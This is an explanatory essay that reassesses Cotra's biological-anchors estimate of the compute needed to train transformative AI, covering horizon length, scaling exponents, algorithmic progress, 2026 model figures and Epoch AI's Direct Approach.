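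For the four estimates based on F, her answer looks sound. If a model has an F of 10^16, its environment could use another 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and only double the total. Sempere estimates that Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so that much computation could run 20,000 copies of the game for every copy of the model.

The evolution anchor leaves much less room for simulating an environment, because its typical creature is a worm. One of Sempere's readers calculated that adding 40 percent to Cotra's total would provide a good graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, which he thought was probably enough. Divided among the worms, that extra computation is only a few thousand FLOP/s each. Simulating every worm's surroundings at 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP.

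Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to improve on Sempere's estimate but gave up after about 20 hours. The figures they collected from other critics show why. Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take about 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil's estimate, which converts the sunlight reaching the Earth into FLOP at the physical limit of efficiency, is 10^45. When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the efficiency of a human brain, they got 6 × 10^40, slightly less than Cotra's original figure. The answer depends almost entirely on how much detail the simulated world needs, and evolution offers no guidance on that because it took place in the real world, which didn't have to be simulated. Ahuja and Schmidt considered looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but decided that this would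 defeat the purpose of the anchor, which appealed because it started from what evolution had actually used rather than an estimate of what it might have needed.

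## How the assumptions have held up since 2020

Nobody has trained a transformative model yet, so we don't know how much computation training one takes. But researchers have since studied most of the inputs to Cotra's estimate separately. Her exponent for data was slightly too low, today's models run on a tiny fraction of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and algorithms have improved much faster than she forecast. Horizon length is still the input nobody knows how to measure well.

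### Horizon length

The closest thing to a direct test of H comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks of many sizes on simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training, so they rated each network by the least computation that any network in its family needed to reach the same score.

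Hilton and colleagues used the toy task to vary the horizon and nothing else. The network labelled one digit per step and was rewarded immediately, but the training algorithm also credited each reward to earlier actions, over a span of h steps. The digits were unrelated, so a longer span only added noise. In theory, the data needed should then be a fixed amount, which the task requires at any horizon, plus an amount proportional to h. They varied h from 1 to 256 and counted the steps needed to reach 99 percent accuracy. The results fitted the theory closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks.

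Cotra's formula has no fixed part, so it can overstate how much more data a longer horizon requires. Suppose the fixed part is 100 times as large as the amount each step of horizon adds. Raising the horizon from 1 to 100 then requires about twice the data, where her formula would give 100 times as much. A horizon of a million requires about 10,000 times as much data as a horizon of 1, and beyond that, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the data. Hilton and colleagues say their result "validates and refines" her analysis, but they don't know whether the fixed part becomes negligible in any realistic task. Their h is also narrower than her effective horizon, which accounts for rare and noisy rewards as well.

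The comparison between tasks supports Cotra more clearly. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with a horizon of 1, so the data multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues also suggest that FLOP per forward pass may be a better measure of size than parameters when networks differ a lot in design, which is an argument for starting from F, as Cotra did.

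Forecasters would need to know H for a particular job, such as running a company. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, reaches what it calls a weak conclusion, that H is too hard to measure to be useful for forecasting. Fitting a scaling law to the task itself takes many carefully tuned training runs, and even OpenAI had made mistakes with such experiments. Estimating H from how long feedback takes probably gives too high a figure, because someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback long before the long-term results are in.

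A language model learns first from single tokens and only later from rewards for longer pieces of work, so it has no single horizon. The Epoch researcher suggested estimating each phase separately but had not tried it. Otherwise, the researcher recommended keeping Cotra's broad ranges but favouring the shorter horizons within them.

In Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander instead considers the short-horizon estimate ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet still aren't transformative. His evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, whose "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. H, however, is the amount of data in one training sample. OpenAI Five, for example, played whole games of Dota although its training horizon was only a few minutes. If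 models that learned mostly from single tokens can now do tasks that take people hours, that seems to favour short horizons.

Jacob Cannell, who bases his own forecast on comparisons between neural networks and animal brains, thinks the concept of horizon length is ill-formed. He argues that if it mattered, papers on scaling laws would already include it. He also thinks that Cotra's formula, applied to the past, would imply that neural networks are far from matching primate vision, which he believes they have already matched. Horizon length might stand for the sparsity of rewards or the demands of meta-learning, but he argues that researchers can overcome sparse rewards by training a network to predict all of its data, and can do without meta-learning if it takes too much compute.

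One reader replied that the absence of a term from papers proves nothing, and asked to see the numbers for vision. The study by Hilton and colleagues answers the point about papers. The numbers for vision don't support Cannell's case against H. He puts vision at about a tenth of the brain's computation, or 10^14 FLOP/s, which on Cotra's ratio means about 3 × 10^12 parameters. People recognise roughly ten pictures per second, so H can be a tenth of a second. The formula then gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is some 600 times what GPT-3 took and far more than any image-recognition network of 2020 had used. If those networks did match the visual cortex, the formula was badly wrong. But the horizon in this calculation is already about as short as it could be, so the error would have to lie in F or in the number of samples. Cannell's better argument is that researchers can avoid long horizons,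 which agrees with what the Epoch researcher found.

### Data and model size

Cotra's formula assumes that data grows as P^α, with α = 0.8. Hilton and colleagues measured a related quantity, the rate at which the best network size grows with the training budget. Converted to α, their results range from 0.25 to 1.5 across tasks, though they don't trust the exact values. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found a more reliable value for language, about 1. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found the equivalent of 0.37 in 2020, so Cotra's guess was closer to the Chinchilla result than theirs was.

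The correction makes little difference. Her formula gives about 10 samples per parameter for a network of GPT-3's size, but only about 2 at 3 × 10^14 parameters. If the ratio stayed at 10, as an α of 1 implies, training would take about 4.4 times as much computation, which is small next to the thousandfold steps between her ranges of H. The exponent still has to be chosen carefully, because the formula extrapolates to a network 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and at that size each change of 0.1 in α doubles or halves the result.

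### F for the models of 2026

Many large models are now of the mixture-of-experts type and use only some of their parameters for each token. Take an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, with 40 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter and 3 tokens per subjective second:

F = 2 × (4 × 10^10) × 3 ≈ 2 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second

This is about a quarter of GPT-3's figure and 40,000 times lower than Cotra's 10^16. It leaves out the computation for attention, the step that brings in information from earlier text. That computation can add a good deal when the text is long. Companies with closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. That would make F about 3 × 10^12, still more than 3,000 times lower than Cotra's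 figure.

Long written reasoning doesn't close the gap. If only the final answer counted as data, the open-weight model would have to write about 40,000 reasoning tokens per answer token to reach 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, or 12 million tokens for a 300-token answer. Comparing the totals for a whole task avoids deciding which tokens count. On Cotra's estimate, a person's brain uses about 4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour of work. The model could write 45 million tokens with the same amount of computation, so if it finishes the same job in a million tokens, it uses about a fiftieth as much.

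These figures also bear on Cotra's remark that the models of 2020 should rank somewhere between bees and mice. Direct comparisons with animals have been inconclusive. Cannell compared a cat with VPT, an OpenAI program that learned to play Minecraft from recordings of human players and then from rewards. VPT could craft diamond tools, which he thought no cat could learn to do even with its brain wired into the game. An organiser of a Minecraft competition rated VPT well below a cat, and the two disagreed about whether the same method would succeed in a simulated cat's life.

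At an F of 2 × 10^11, the open-weight model still falls between a bee and a mouse, yet models of this kind write working software, which is far beyond a mouse's abilities. Either F was always a poor way to rank models against animals, or better algorithms now get far more out of each FLOP than those of 2020 did. Cotra's framework allows for the second possibility, since she meant her figure of 10^16 to apply only to the algorithms of 2020.

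### Training cost in 2020 terms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company trained its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records. backslashN adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

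Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, so a comparison today has to allow for six years of algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They measured how the score rose with training compute within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given score falls sixfold each year, but estimates from different families range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

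| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Cotra's medians passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end in Ho and colleagues | 10^26 | None |
| 1.3 | Cotra's forecast | 5 × 10^26 | None |
| 3 | Epoch AI's figure in Astral Codex Ten | 7 × 10^28 | Lifetime |
| 6 | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 5 × 10^30 | Lifetime |
| 50 | High end in Ho and colleagues | 2 × 10^36 | Lifetime, short and medium horizon, genome |

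Neither Kaplan nor Ho and colleagues make these conversions, which are rough calculations. The conversions assume that the gain was the same every year and at every scale, but Ho and colleagues didn't have the data to check whether it depends on scale. On the central estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models took at most about 5 × 10^30 FLOP to train in 2020 terms. That is half of Cotra's short-horizon median and about 1/6,000 of her medium-horizon median.

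These models don't meet Cotra's definition of transformative. The world economy would have to double every two and a half years, which means growing by 32 percent a year, and actual growth has been nowhere near that. A model could in principle qualify before its effects appear, since the definition concerns what many copies would do once at work, but Alexander also writes of general AI as still to come. The lack of a transformative model so far fits Cotra's estimates, except for the lifetime anchor, which she weighted lightly and which gave a 50 percent chance that 10^28 FLOP would be enough.

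The same conversion narrows the gap in F. Training compute grows as F^1.8, so a 47,000-fold reduction in training compute is equivalent to a 390-fold reduction in F if it all came from making networks smaller. In 2020 terms, F would then be about 10^14 for the open-weight model and about 10^15, level with the brain, for a model with 450 billion active parameters. Both are still below 10^16. Some of the reduction must have come from better use of data, so the true equivalents are probably lower.

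### Growth rates and the date

The estimates of training compute have survived so far, but 2050 now looks late. Astral Codex Ten bases its explanation on the work of John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the model by Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI. Crox measured the growth in effective compute, which is the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700, and effective compute grew as much as they had expected it to grow in 11 years.

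Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30 percent a year, and it improved by 200 percent. On these figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in her forecast, measured in orders of magnitude, and spending, chip prices and longer training runs account for the rest. Her main source was a study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could optimise for one directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

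An error in a growth rate shows up within a few years, while an error in F or H changes the target and may go unnoticed until someone reaches it. The growth rate also affects how much an error in F or H matters. If F should have been ten times higher, training would take 63 times as much computation, which would delay reaching the target by about three years at the growth Cotra expected but less than two at the growth Crox found. A thousandfold error in H would shift the date by five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. This is why Alexander can say that the choice of horizon hardly matters compared with the rate of algorithmic progress.

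With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander counts it in the model's favour that 2030 matches current opinion. This match is weak support for the values of F and H, because current opinion is based on the same trends and the forecast event hasn't happened yet. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing two years after Cotra, had already guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for quantities such as the growth in efficiency, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. She gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Alexander supposes that Cotra's own median is now earlier than the 2040 she gave in 2022.

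### An estimate without the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates training compute with neither F nor H. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss of a perfect predictor. The closer the model's loss L comes to E, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI assumes that a model would probably be transformative if it could write scientific papers that expert judges can't tell from real ones. It estimates that a judge would have to read between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and assumes that a human judge needs about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal one.

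This rough calculation uses the middle of the range, which is about 21,000 tokens for a human judge or 400 for an ideal one. If the ideal judge requires odds of nine to one, the model's loss may exceed E by only about 0.0055 per token. With Epoch AI's central values for the constants, the network that reaches this loss with the least training compute has about 9 × 10^14 parameters and needs about 10^34 FLOP. The parameter count is within a factor of three of the one Cotra derived from the brain. Epoch AI treats such a training compute estimate as a soft upper bound and shifts it towards 10^25 FLOP, which lowers this one to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

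The agreement on parameters may be luck, because the result is extremely sensitive to the exponents. Epoch AI gives b as 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and raising it to 0.33 cuts the computation about 600-fold. The factor of 53 comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Leaving out the brain therefore replaces one guess with others that are about as uncertain.

Epoch AI's median date was 2029, with an 80 percent range from 2025 to 2084, though it did not present these as its overall view. Its requirement of 3 × 10^31 FLOP assumes 2023 algorithms. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, that would be equivalent to about 6 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is between Cotra's short- and medium-horizon medians. The two methods therefore give similar compute requirements, and Epoch AI's earlier date is probably due more to faster growth than to a lower requirement.
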